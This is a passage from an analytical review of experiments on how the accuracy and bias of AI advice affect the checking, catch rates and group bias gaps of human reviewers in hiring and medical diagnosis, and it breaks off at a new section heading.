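Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on people who receive advice of different quality. It starts from a formal model in which a recruiter can spend effort on a check that always reveals the truth about a candidate. The recruiter checks only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt, which is the c/L rule applied to one candidate at a time. A more accurate AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates, and the final decisions can become less accurate.

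The model depends heavily on the assumption that checks never fail. Under that assumption, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions, because the recruiter has to check everyone. If checks can fail, Dell'Acqua expects a weaker version of the same pattern.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used real people's data from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters received their hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

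Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a near-perfect one, or none. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, with feedback after each decision. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Dell'Acqua measured effort by the seconds recruiters spent on each CV and by their clicks, since they had to click to reveal each part of the CV. The figures below for each AI are the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect.

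| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Decisions that matched the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the worse one and followed its advice far more often. But they spent almost as long as recruiters with no AI, and that small difference could easily be chance. "Falling asleep" is a slightly misleading description, because the worse AI slowed people down while the better one left their speed roughly unchanged. Clicks hardly differed, so recruiters with the worse AI didn't spend the extra time uncovering more of the CV. Perhaps they were working out whether to believe the advice.

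The results for the near-perfect AI fit the cost explanation poorly. Recruiters had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they still spent 19 seconds on each CV and revealed as much of it as other participants did. They overruled the AI in about 15% of decisions, nearly always wrongly. Recruiters applying the c/L rule would have stopped looking at the CVs.

The effect on decisions is weaker than the effect on time. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the worse and the better AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua bases the main claim, that the worse AI led to better judgements, on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference on that scale is borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

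Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters were right when the AI was wrong, but the averages allow a rough calculation. If following the AI means making the decision it recommended, the agreement rate and the accuracy imply that recruiters caught about 52% of the better AI's errors and about 95% of the worse one's. When the advice was correct, recruiters would have been right 78% of the time with the better AI and 69% with the worse. The 95% is hard to believe for people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so the published averages may not fit together exactly. The lower catch rate with the better AI is consistent with the difference in how often recruiters followed the advice. But the two AIs made different mistakes, and the better one's may have been harder to spot.

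### What the recruiters had read about their AI

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the two groups differed in more than the AI's accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI read that it performed "very well", that the firm was "very pleased" with it, that it made "a few" mistakes and that the "vast majority" of its recommendations, about 85%, were correct. Recruiters with the worse AI read "well", "pleased", "some" mistakes and the "large majority", about 75%. Any of these phrases could have changed how recruiters behaved. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, because people seldom react differently to numbers in that range, and proposes a replication that mixes the phrases.

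The recruiters had only a little experience with their AI. Over eight practice applications, the better AI would make about 1.2 errors and the worse one would make two, a difference few people could notice. Their impressions of the AI's accuracy probably came mostly from the descriptions they were given.

This matters less for the cost explanation than for the paper's advice to employers. Under the c/L rule, reviewers respond to the error rate they expect, and praise can change that expectation. But if the wording alone slowed recruiters down, an employer has no reason to choose a worse AI. As Collins points out, it could buy the better one and describe it soberly.

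Collins also questions the aim of keeping recruiters alert. The better AI was right 85% of the time, and recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Recruiters who used the worse AI were about as accurate as it was. Collins would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% AI did about two points better than those without an AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick overstates the result in a passage from *Co-Intelligence* that Collins quotes, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with low-quality AI or none. Peng and colleagues also varied the AI in a hiring task, but to see how it affected bias.

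### When the AI is more accurate than the person

The recruiters' results fit a pattern across many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues split their meta-analysis by whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When the person was more accurate, people working with AI outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, people working with it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, though still 0.74 better than the unaided person. No other feature they examined made as clear a difference. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect.

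The shortfall is mostly evidence that reviewers intervened too often or in the wrong cases, because reviewers who stopped checking completely once the AI became more accurate than they were would match it exactly. Reviewers may also have caught fewer errors, but the meta-analysis compares overall performance and can't show this. The experiments it compares also differ in their tasks and participants, not just in the AI's accuracy.

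Participants in these experiments also had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. In the only ten papers that included feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (by 0.12), while in the other papers they did worse (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally.

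The short sessions are the bigger problem for studying how accuracy affects checking. An AI that errs once in a hundred cases would make no errors in most 30-trial sessions, so such experiments can show little about what happens to reviewers of a very accurate AI.

### Reliable automation and rare targets

Researchers worried about highly reliable machines long before current AI systems. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with a job they do badly, which is to monitor a system that nearly always works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Researchers who later studied cockpits and control rooms used the term "complacency" for insufficient monitoring of automation that people trust. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment follows from this work, but it compared prescribing with and without software and did not vary how reliable the software was.

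In a separate line of research, psychologists ask people to search images for an object and vary how often it appears. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people miss the object more often when it is rare. This finding is relevant to baggage screening and mammography, where almost every bag or scan contains nothing dangerous.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on limiting how much AI output goes to human review, Naito (2026) draws on both literatures to argue that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and also miss a disproportionate share of the errors that occur. In ordinary monitoring these effects occur together, because people trust a reliable machine and its errors are rare. The search experiments come closer to isolating the effect of rarity because there is no machine to trust, although people can still stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

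How well this transfers to AI advice probably depends on what checking involves. A radiologist looking for a tumour that the software missed is doing a visual search, so rarity should matter a lot. Someone who compares a figure with the filing it came from only has to see that two numbers differ. Lijo's AI reviewers always saw the difference once they looked, but the experiment can't settle whether rarity matters even for AI reviewers, because none of the drafts contained an error when the stated error rate was 2%.

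### When a reliable AI stops being reliable

If accurate AI makes people less watchful, they may not notice when it breaks. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. All participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

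The advice was right for 90% of the sounds in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the physicians saw the advice first, while the other half had to classify each sound before seeing the advice and could then change their answer.

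Physicians' average accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The answers they gave before seeing the advice did not get significantly worse over the session, so the sounds had not become much harder.

Few of the physicians noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of them (12.5%) mentioned it when asked an open question afterwards, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. The physicians' average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

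Physicians' accuracy could have fallen without their becoming less careful. Suppose that throughout the session they were right on 84% of the sounds where the advice was right and 58% of those where it was wrong. Their accuracy would then be 81% in the first block and 58% in the last, as observed. Strikingly, though, they didn't become more careful. The experiment had no group whose AI was bad from the start, so it can't show whether the good first block made physicians less watchful later.

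Skipped checks can't be the whole explanation either. The physicians who had to answer before seeing the advice had already listened to the sound and made a judgement, so they had done most of the work of checking. In the last block, they still changed correct answers to wrong ones and did worse than those who saw the advice first (52% against 65%).

If the physicians believed the 96% figure, this was reasonable. Take a physician who is right 80% of the time alone and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, a 96% accurate AI is right in about 86% of cases, so the physician should defer to it. This adds to the c/L rule the condition that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. The more accurate reviewers think the AI is, the less often their own judgement should prevail. The physicians' mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure after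 it had stopped being true.

The study was small, and the mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people for reasons unrelated to the advice. The decline was also steep and always came in the same order. A hospital's AI would more likely get slightly worse at one kind of case, which would presumably be even harder to notice.

### Which of the three reasons has support

The explanation that people check less because checking takes time and effort has the most direct support, but the evidence from people is thin. Recruiters spent less time on each CV when they believed their AI was better, but no less than recruiters without an AI. The clearest evidence comes from AI systems acting as reviewers, in tests where the errors were held constant and every lookup was recorded. In the heart-sound experiment, people's belief in the AI affected their answers even after they had checked.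 An office investigating a fall in its catch rate should therefore look at how often reviewers change a correct first answer, as well as how long they spend checking.

Experiments on visual search show that people have more trouble finding targets when they are rare. None of the studies of AI advice described here varied how often the AI erred while holding the errors themselves and the checking time constant, so it is unknown how much the rarity of errors adds to the loss from reduced checking.

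No experiment here isolates the effect of the remaining errors being harder to catch, but there is some reason to expect one. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters did much worse on the items the AI got wrong than on the rest, so the AI's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people find difficult. That doesn't establish that the tendency gets stronger as an AI improves, but this would be the easiest of the three reasons to test. Researchers would only need to collect the cases that the old and the new AI each get wrong and give both sets to people who see no advice. If people do worse on the new AI's errors, the catch rate would fall after the upgrade even if every reviewer stayed just as careful.

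## Does a more accurate AI make final decisions less biased?

More accurate advice usually improves final decisions for every group affected, but some groups can gain much more than others. The bias gap (the difference between two groups' true positive rates) can shrink or grow, depending on the AI's own gap and on how readily people follow its advice for each group. The hiring study by Peng and colleagues is the most detailed experiment on this.

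### A hiring task with three advisers

Peng and colleagues collected 397,907 short professional biographies from public web pages. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which named the person's job, and masked names as well as they could. Participants had to work out the job from the rest of the text. To make this difficult, the researchers used three pairs of jobs that their models often confused: attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, professor and teacher.

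Participants had to pick exactly four people from a list of eight. Four had the right job and four had a job easily confused with it, with two women and two men in each group. The researchers made 200 such lists for each of six jobs, which gave 9,600 biographies. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the biographies unaided or with one of three advisers, making 38,400 judgements in total. The screen showed only which four people the "AI" recommended, without confidence scores or explanations, and looked the same for every adviser.

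One adviser picked at random. The other two were text classifiers that the researchers had trained on 258,639 of the biographies. One of these, a bag-of-words model, ignores word order. It gives each word a weight for or against each job and adds up the weights, so "surgery" might count towards surgeon. The other, a small neural network, can combine words in more complicated ways, which makes its predictions harder to explain. Both models were simple even when the experiment took place, in August and September 2019, and they are much cruder than current language models.

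In the table, negative gaps favour men, and asterisks mark gaps that differ significantly from zero. The first row averages the published results for the six jobs.

| | Unaided | Random advice | Neural network | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidates found | 57.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| Gap, attorney | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Gap, paralegal | +9* | +7 | +3 | +15* |
| Gap, physician | −2 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
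| Gap, surgeon | −6 | −13* | −3 | −16* |
| Gap, professor | +2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Gap, teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +7 |

Both trained models helped people find more of the right candidates in all six jobs. The neural network was slightly more accurate alone (85% on average, against 83%), but people did better with the bag-of-words model in every job because they followed it more. The average gap, ignoring its direction, rose from about 5 points unaided to 8 with the bag-of-words model, but fell to 2 with the neural network.

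Each list had equal numbers of women and men, so the separate rates can be worked out from the average and the gap. For surgeons, they are:

| Surgeons found | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 58% | 64% |
| With the neural network | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| With the bag-of-words model | 66% | 82% |

People found women surgeons about equally often with either model. The gap between men and women was wider with the bag-of-words model only because people found many more of the men with it. An employer who switched to the neural network to narrow the gap would find almost no additional women and would overlook about 50 more men out of 400. For paralegals, the switch would help at least the men, since people found 66.5% of them with the neural network and 62.5% with the bag-of-words model.

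### Did the neural network reduce human bias?

Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias while the bag-of-words model increased it. They describe the neural network as having no significant bias, but their results table shows significant gaps in three of the six jobs (+11 points for paralegals, +9 for physicians and −7 for surgeons). In all three, people who saw the network's advice had smaller gaps than the network did, so they can't have become less biased just by copying an unbiased adviser.

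A simpler explanation for the bag-of-words results is that people adopted some of the model's picks and made the rest as they would have alone. If so, their gap should move towards the model's gap by the same proportion as their accuracy moves towards the model's accuracy. The model alone found 82% of surgeons, with a gap of −16 points. With its advice, people went from 61% to 74%, about 62% of the way, so their gap should have gone from −6 to about −12, but it was actually −16. Across the six jobs, this calculation is within about five points of every gap observed with the bag-of-words model.

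The calculation is less accurate for the neural network. The gaps for paralegals and teachers were six or seven points smaller than it predicts. This could be a real reduction in bias, but random advice had a similar effect on the teacher gap, which fell from +10 to +3. Peng and colleagues noticed this and wondered whether advice that people can't make sense of leads them to reflect more. The unaided group's gap may instead have been large by chance.

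The surgeon result is also hard to interpret because people who saw random picks had a gap of −13 points, almost as large as with the bag-of-words model, even though random picks don't systematically favor men. Each gap compares 400 women with 400 men, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. The true gap could therefore have been about −10 points both without advice and with random advice.

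The researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether it changed between conditions. A gap that is not significant without advice but is significant with it may not have changed at all. The evidence for a difference between the two trained models is stronger, because their gaps were 13 points apart for surgeons and 12 for paralegals, more than chance would easily produce. The choice of model therefore probably affected the gap, but it is much less clear that either model made people more or less biased than they were without advice.

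The rule that people had to pick exactly four may also have made the gaps larger. Anyone who misses a surgeon has to pick a physician instead, so errors come in pairs. Suppose a participant has already picked two surgeons and, by mistake, one physician. The two remaining surgeons are a woman and a man, and only one place is left. Even a slight preference for men decides who gets it, while someone judging each biography separately could accept both. Peng and colleagues chose the limit partly because it makes bias easier to observe. Real shortlists also have limited places, but a doctor can diagnose any number of patients with the same disease.

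### Why people followed one model more than the other

People accepted between 70% and 81% of the bag-of-words model's errors, depending on the job, and between 50% and 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trust a bag-of-words model more because it is easier to understand. They did not test this explanation, and participants had little basis for understanding the model. Participants saw no word weights and, as the study describes it, only one list each, which would leave no time to learn how the model behaved.

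The bag-of-words model's errors might instead have been harder to spot. The published figures make it possible to check, because they include how often unaided people agreed with each model. If people are right with probability *h*, the model is right with probability *a*, and they agree on a share *g* of the biographies, then both are wrong on a share

(1 + g − a − h)/2

For surgeons, unaided people and the bag-of-words model gave the same answer on 57.5% of biographies (*g*). The model was right on 82% (*a*) and unaided people on 61% (*h*), so both were wrong on about 7%. Since the model was wrong on 18%, unaided people would have been right on about 60% of its errors. With the model's advice, people were right on only 19% of them.

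The same calculation for all six jobs gives these averages:

| Share of the model's errors that people got right | Unaided | With that model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | about 55% | 38% |
| Bag-of-words | about 54% | 24% |

The two models' errors were about equally difficult for people working alone, so difficulty doesn't explain why people accepted more errors from the bag-of-words model. These figures also add to the evidence that people catch fewer of an AI's errors after seeing its advice.

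It is not known why the bag-of-words model was more persuasive. Perhaps its picks more often contained an obvious word like "surgical", which a hurried reader could take as confirmation. An experiment could test this by showing people the same recommendations with and without the words that most influenced the model.

### How advice can help everyone and still widen a gap

In the surgeon figures, both women and men do better with advice, but the gap between them grows. This can happen even when the AI is equally accurate for both groups. In an invented example, a doctor working alone correctly diagnoses 20 of 100 patients with light skin and 16 of 100 with dark skin. An AI is right on half of the cases the doctor misses in each group, and the doctor never gives up a correct diagnosis. For the missed cases, the doctor accepts half of the AI's correct suggestions for patients with light skin,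 but only a third for patients with dark skin. Correct diagnoses rise to 40 for light skin and 30 for dark skin, so the gap grows from 4 patients to 10.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Missed, but AI is right | 40 | 42 | |
| Useful suggestions accepted | 20 | 14 | |
| Correct with AI | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Both groups are much better off, but the gap has grown from 4 points to 10. If the doctor had accepted half of the useful suggestions in both groups, the final scores would have been 40 and 37, shrinking the gap to 3. Advice that is equally accurate for both groups tends to narrow a gap when people follow it equally often for both, because the group with more missed diagnoses has more to gain.

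A wider gap matters more when people compete for the same outcome. One patient's correct diagnosis does not harm another patient, but in hiring, a woman whose chance of being shortlisted rises from 58% to 66% may still become less likely to get the job if the men's chance rises from 64% to 82%.

### Diagnoses on light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) found a widening gap of this kind among doctors. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The 364 photographs showed 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight main diseases. Physicians could enter up to three diagnoses for each photograph. They then saw an AI's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. After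 each photograph, they learned the right answer.

The researchers randomly gave each physician one of two AI advisers. The first was a real image classifier that was right on 47% of the photographs. The second was the same classifier with 65% of its errors replaced by correct answers, which raised its accuracy to 84%. Physicians knew that the AI made mistakes, but not how many. Each adviser was about as accurate on dark skin as on light skin. On the eight main diseases, the weaker one was right on 58% of photographs of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin, and the stronger one on 82% and 84%, respectively.

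Without AI, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of all photographs and primary care physicians for 19%. Both groups did about four points worse on dark skin, though for dermatologists the difference was clear only for the leading diagnosis. The weaker AI raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis on the main diseases from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care physicians. It did not significantly change the gap between light and dark skin for dermatologists, but widened it by five points for primary care physicians, who improved on both but more on light skin.

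The AI's mistakes probably did little to widen the gap between skin tones. When the AI was wrong, physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. Since the AI was also about equally accurate on both skin tones, the gap most likely widened because primary care physicians adopted fewer of its correct suggestions for dark skin.

Groh and colleagues think primary care physicians may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The rash from Lyme disease, for example, is often red or pink on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on darker skin. Two other findings from the study fit this explanation. Without AI, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. And 67% of primary care physicians felt they had not had enough training in diagnosing patients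 with darker skin, compared with 33% of dermatologists.

The evidence that the AI widened the gap is stronger than the evidence that its effect differed between the two kinds of physician. A direct test showed a difference when the researchers counted every diagnosis on the physician's list, including the AI's suggestion (p = 0.03). For the leading diagnosis alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

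A dermatologist might later correct some of the wrong diagnoses that primary care physicians make from photographs. Without AI, these physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist.

### A later study with a more accurate AI

The closest replication found smaller gaps with AI. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. They also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles with an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. The AI diagnoses came from image classifiers, but some participants also saw explanations written by a separate model, GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023.

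| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Light–dark gap without AI | Light–dark gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 11.5% | about 33% | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Public | 69.7% | 75.8% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |

Xu and colleagues, whose team includes Groh and three others from the earlier study, argue that the AI's accuracy explains the different results. They report that in the earlier experiment, the 84% accurate adviser narrowed the gap for primary care physicians, while the 47% accurate adviser widened it. But the 2024 article gives no figure for the stronger adviser's effect on the gap, and neither article reports testing whether the two advisers' effects differed. A confirmed difference would be the best evidence that more accurate advice reduces bias, because the researchers assigned the two advisers at random.

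The reductions in the newer study are also uncertain. Neither of the physicians' two gaps differs significantly from zero. For the public, the change in the gap is not significant (p = 0.36). The estimate reported with that test suggests a slightly wider gap, which is inconsistent with the other published figures.

Xu and colleagues suspect that a less accurate AI misleads physicians more on dark skin because those cases are harder for them. That is possible, but wrong suggestions did little harm in either experiment with physicians. It seems more likely that people took up correct suggestions differently. The physicians in the newer study were also right on only 11.5% of images without AI, so there were few correct answers that wrong suggestions could change.

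A smaller overall gap may also hide which mistakes remain. Almost all of the public's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The reported gap between light and dark skin combines harmless moles and melanomas, so it doesn't show whether people missed fewer cancers on dark skin.

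### When better average accuracy leaves a group worse off

Advice can also harm one group while improving the average. In Zewe's MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says that wrong advice hurt members of the public more than correct advice helped them. Their accuracy rose overall only because the AI was usually right. Among those who saw GPT-4V's explanations, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. At those rates, the AI improves accuracy only if it is right in more than 61% of cases (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)).

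The same threshold applies to each group separately. Suppose an AI is right for 90% of patients with light skin and 55% of patients with dark skin, and people respond to its advice the same way for both groups. The accuracy of their final decisions would rise by about 10 points for patients with light skin and fall by about 2 points for patients with dark skin. With equal numbers of patients in each group, average accuracy would rise by about 4 points.

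High accuracy limits how large an AI's own gap can be, but the limit is weak when one group is small. With two groups of equal size, an AI that finds 95% of affected people can have a gap of at most 10 points, because even if all the people it missed were in one group, it would still find 90% of that group. If the smaller group makes up only 10% of affected people, the same AI could find everyone in the larger group and only half of the smaller one. Peng and colleagues used equal numbers of women and men, and Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of images of light and dark skin. In a clinic where few patients have dark skin, an AI with high average accuracy could have a much larger gap.

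### What newer hiring models change

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Peng and colleagues with current language models as advisers. Newer work on résumé screening mostly examines how biased the models are on their own or how people respond to biased advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment of the second kind by Wilson and colleagues.

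*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models, using matched résumés to compare how they treated applicants of different races, with 24,024 paired job postings per model. The direction of the racial bias reversed between model generations, which is a reason to doubt that bias simply fades as models improve. Models that favoured names associated with white applicants also tended to favour men's names.

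The audit had no human reviewers, so it can't show what would happen to final hiring decisions. But it means an employer that upgrades its AI may change which applicants lose out. If its recruiters had learned to look again at applicants the old model underrated, they might now give a second chance to people the new model already favours.

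## Do human reviewers correct a biased AI?

In experiments, people seldom notice an AI's bias and compensate for it, but they often weaken its effect because they ignore some of the AI's advice.

Human reviewers can weaken an AI's bias without correcting it. Suppose an AI recommends the man in 80 of 100 pairs, each made up of a man and an equally good woman. Recruiters working alone would choose the man in 50. If they follow the AI in a random half of the pairs and decide the rest alone, they choose the man in 65. This halves the bias, but also halves the benefit of any good advice the AI gives. To correct the bias, recruiters would have to overrule the AI's biased recommendations more often than its sound ones.

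### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on whether human reviewers correct a biased AI. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran it with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

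The applicants were 528 members of the public. The researchers measured job performance by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured loan repayment by lending each applicant a sum worth €4.30, tripling it, and letting the applicant choose how much to return. The researchers could therefore measure the result of choosing any applicant.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

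The discriminatory models were more accurate than the fair models, at 91% to 92% against 84.5%, so a company that chose its AI by accuracy would have picked a discriminatory one. The advantage might be smaller with new applicants, because the researchers used all their data for training and cross-validation and kept no separate test set.

Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, either unaided or with one of the AIs, which graded applicants on every characteristic and overall. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not. Professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

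The reviewers followed the advice only weakly. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they earned no more with advice than without it. They also followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

The generic AI still changed whom professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained.

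### How weak advice reversed a preference

Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse their preference between men and women if the original preference is slight and the advice nearly always favors the same sex. Suppose unaided recruiters choose the man in 48 of 100 mixed pairs, and the generic AI recommends him in 80. If recruiters adopt the AI's recommendation in a tenth of the pairs, which is roughly what the 55% figure implies, they will choose the man in about 51 (0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 80), turning a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men.

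The same arithmetic does not explain the effect of the fair AI. If it recommends the man in half of the pairs, recruiters who follow a tenth of its recommendations still choose him in only 48 of 100 pairs. Perhaps professionals became more reluctant to favour women when they saw an AI rate gender as irrelevant. A preference as small as the one in this example could also disappear by chance.

Women almost certainly did better with human reviewers than they would have if the generic AI had decided alone, because it strongly favoured men and people mostly ignored its advice. But they did worse than with unaided professionals. With the fair AI, the reviewers introduced a preference for Germans that the AI could not apply directly. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for policymakers, concludes that human oversight alone is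 not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not suggest that removing the reviewers would make a discriminatory AI fairer.

The professionals also had a reason not to correct the generic AI, since they were paid for performance and its advice was probably the better guide to it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A catch rate would not show what they should have done, because a recommendation counts as right if the chosen applicant performs better, even if the AI preferred that applicant partly because he was a man. A company that considers such a recommendation wrong has to tell its reviewers so and accept that overruling it may reduce accuracy.

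### Shortlists that mirrored the AI

In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 online participants to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. All four were men, and the researchers had chosen résumés that earlier raters considered about equally good. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Applicants' names and their memberships in student and community associations indicated their race.

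Participants screened applicants for one job without advice and then for three more with simulated AI recommendations. For one of those three jobs, the AI recommended one white and one non-white applicant. For another, it recommended both white applicants and neither non-white applicant, or the reverse. For the remaining job, the researchers set a moderate bias based on how often three real language models preferred white applicants when ranking similar résumés. The simulated AI favoured white applicants at these rates for some participants and non-white applicants at the same rates for others.

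Participants had to choose three applicants, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to pick more from one racial group than from the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white applicants. The AI's moderate rates are averages over the three racial comparisons.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
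|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always favours white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-white applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favours non-white applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices differed significantly from the AI's rate only when the AI was completely biased, and even then they resisted little. For high-status jobs, the shifts from 49% to 90% and from 49% to 9% are consistent with people following the AI on about 81% of shortlists and otherwise choosing as they would alone. For low-status jobs, the same calculation gives between 67% and 74%.

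The close match at moderate levels of bias is not very surprising, because each participant saw only one shortlist with moderately biased advice. If most people follow the recommendations they see, the group's overall rate will be close to the AI's, whatever that is. Participants also had almost no chance to notice the bias, because recommending two white applicants for one job could be a coincidence. It becomes evidence of bias only after the AI has done the same for many jobs.

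Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were influenced by them. When the AI always recommended non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants. Prior hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which many employers use in unconscious bias training. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with high-status words. Half of the participants took the test before screening the résumés, and the other half took it afterwards.

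Those who took it first made choices that matched racial stereotypes less closely. For instance, their preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs was about 13 points higher. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but no individual comparison was.

Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with resisting AI. The significant result pools all the shortlists, including those made without any advice, so the test may simply have made people more favourable to some applicants. That would offset the bias of an AI that underrated those applicants but add to the bias of one that already favoured them.

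### Why the two groups followed advice so differently

In the American study, biased advice turned roughly 70% to 80% of likely disagreements with the AI into agreement. In the European study, it turned about 10% of them into agreement, assuming unaided professionals would have agreed with the AI half the time.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how similar the applicants were. The American researchers had made the four qualified applicants about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation and could use it to break a tie. The European applicants differed visibly in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals a basis for disagreeing with the AI. The professionals had also been reminded of their own criteria just before choosing, because they had stated which characteristics they cared about and seen a table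 of their answers.

Time pressure and the rules of the task may have widened the difference. Participants in the American study had less than a minute per résumé, while the European professionals compared six short entries for two people. The American participants also had to fill a fixed number of places, as in the hiring experiment by Peng and colleagues, and could choose equal numbers from each side only by including the unqualified applicant. The researchers excluded the 15% of shortlists that included him. The AI never recommended this applicant, so the exclusions removed some choices that departed from its advice and may have raised the apparent level of compliance.

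The warning about discrimination explains little, because the European professionals followed the fair AI just as weakly. Professional experience may have mattered more, but the American data don't support this, and no experiment has given both kinds of participant the same task. A good test would repeat the American study with applicants of clearly different quality. If people still chose the worse applicant on the AI's advice, that would be much more worrying than following its advice when applicants are equally good.

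### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

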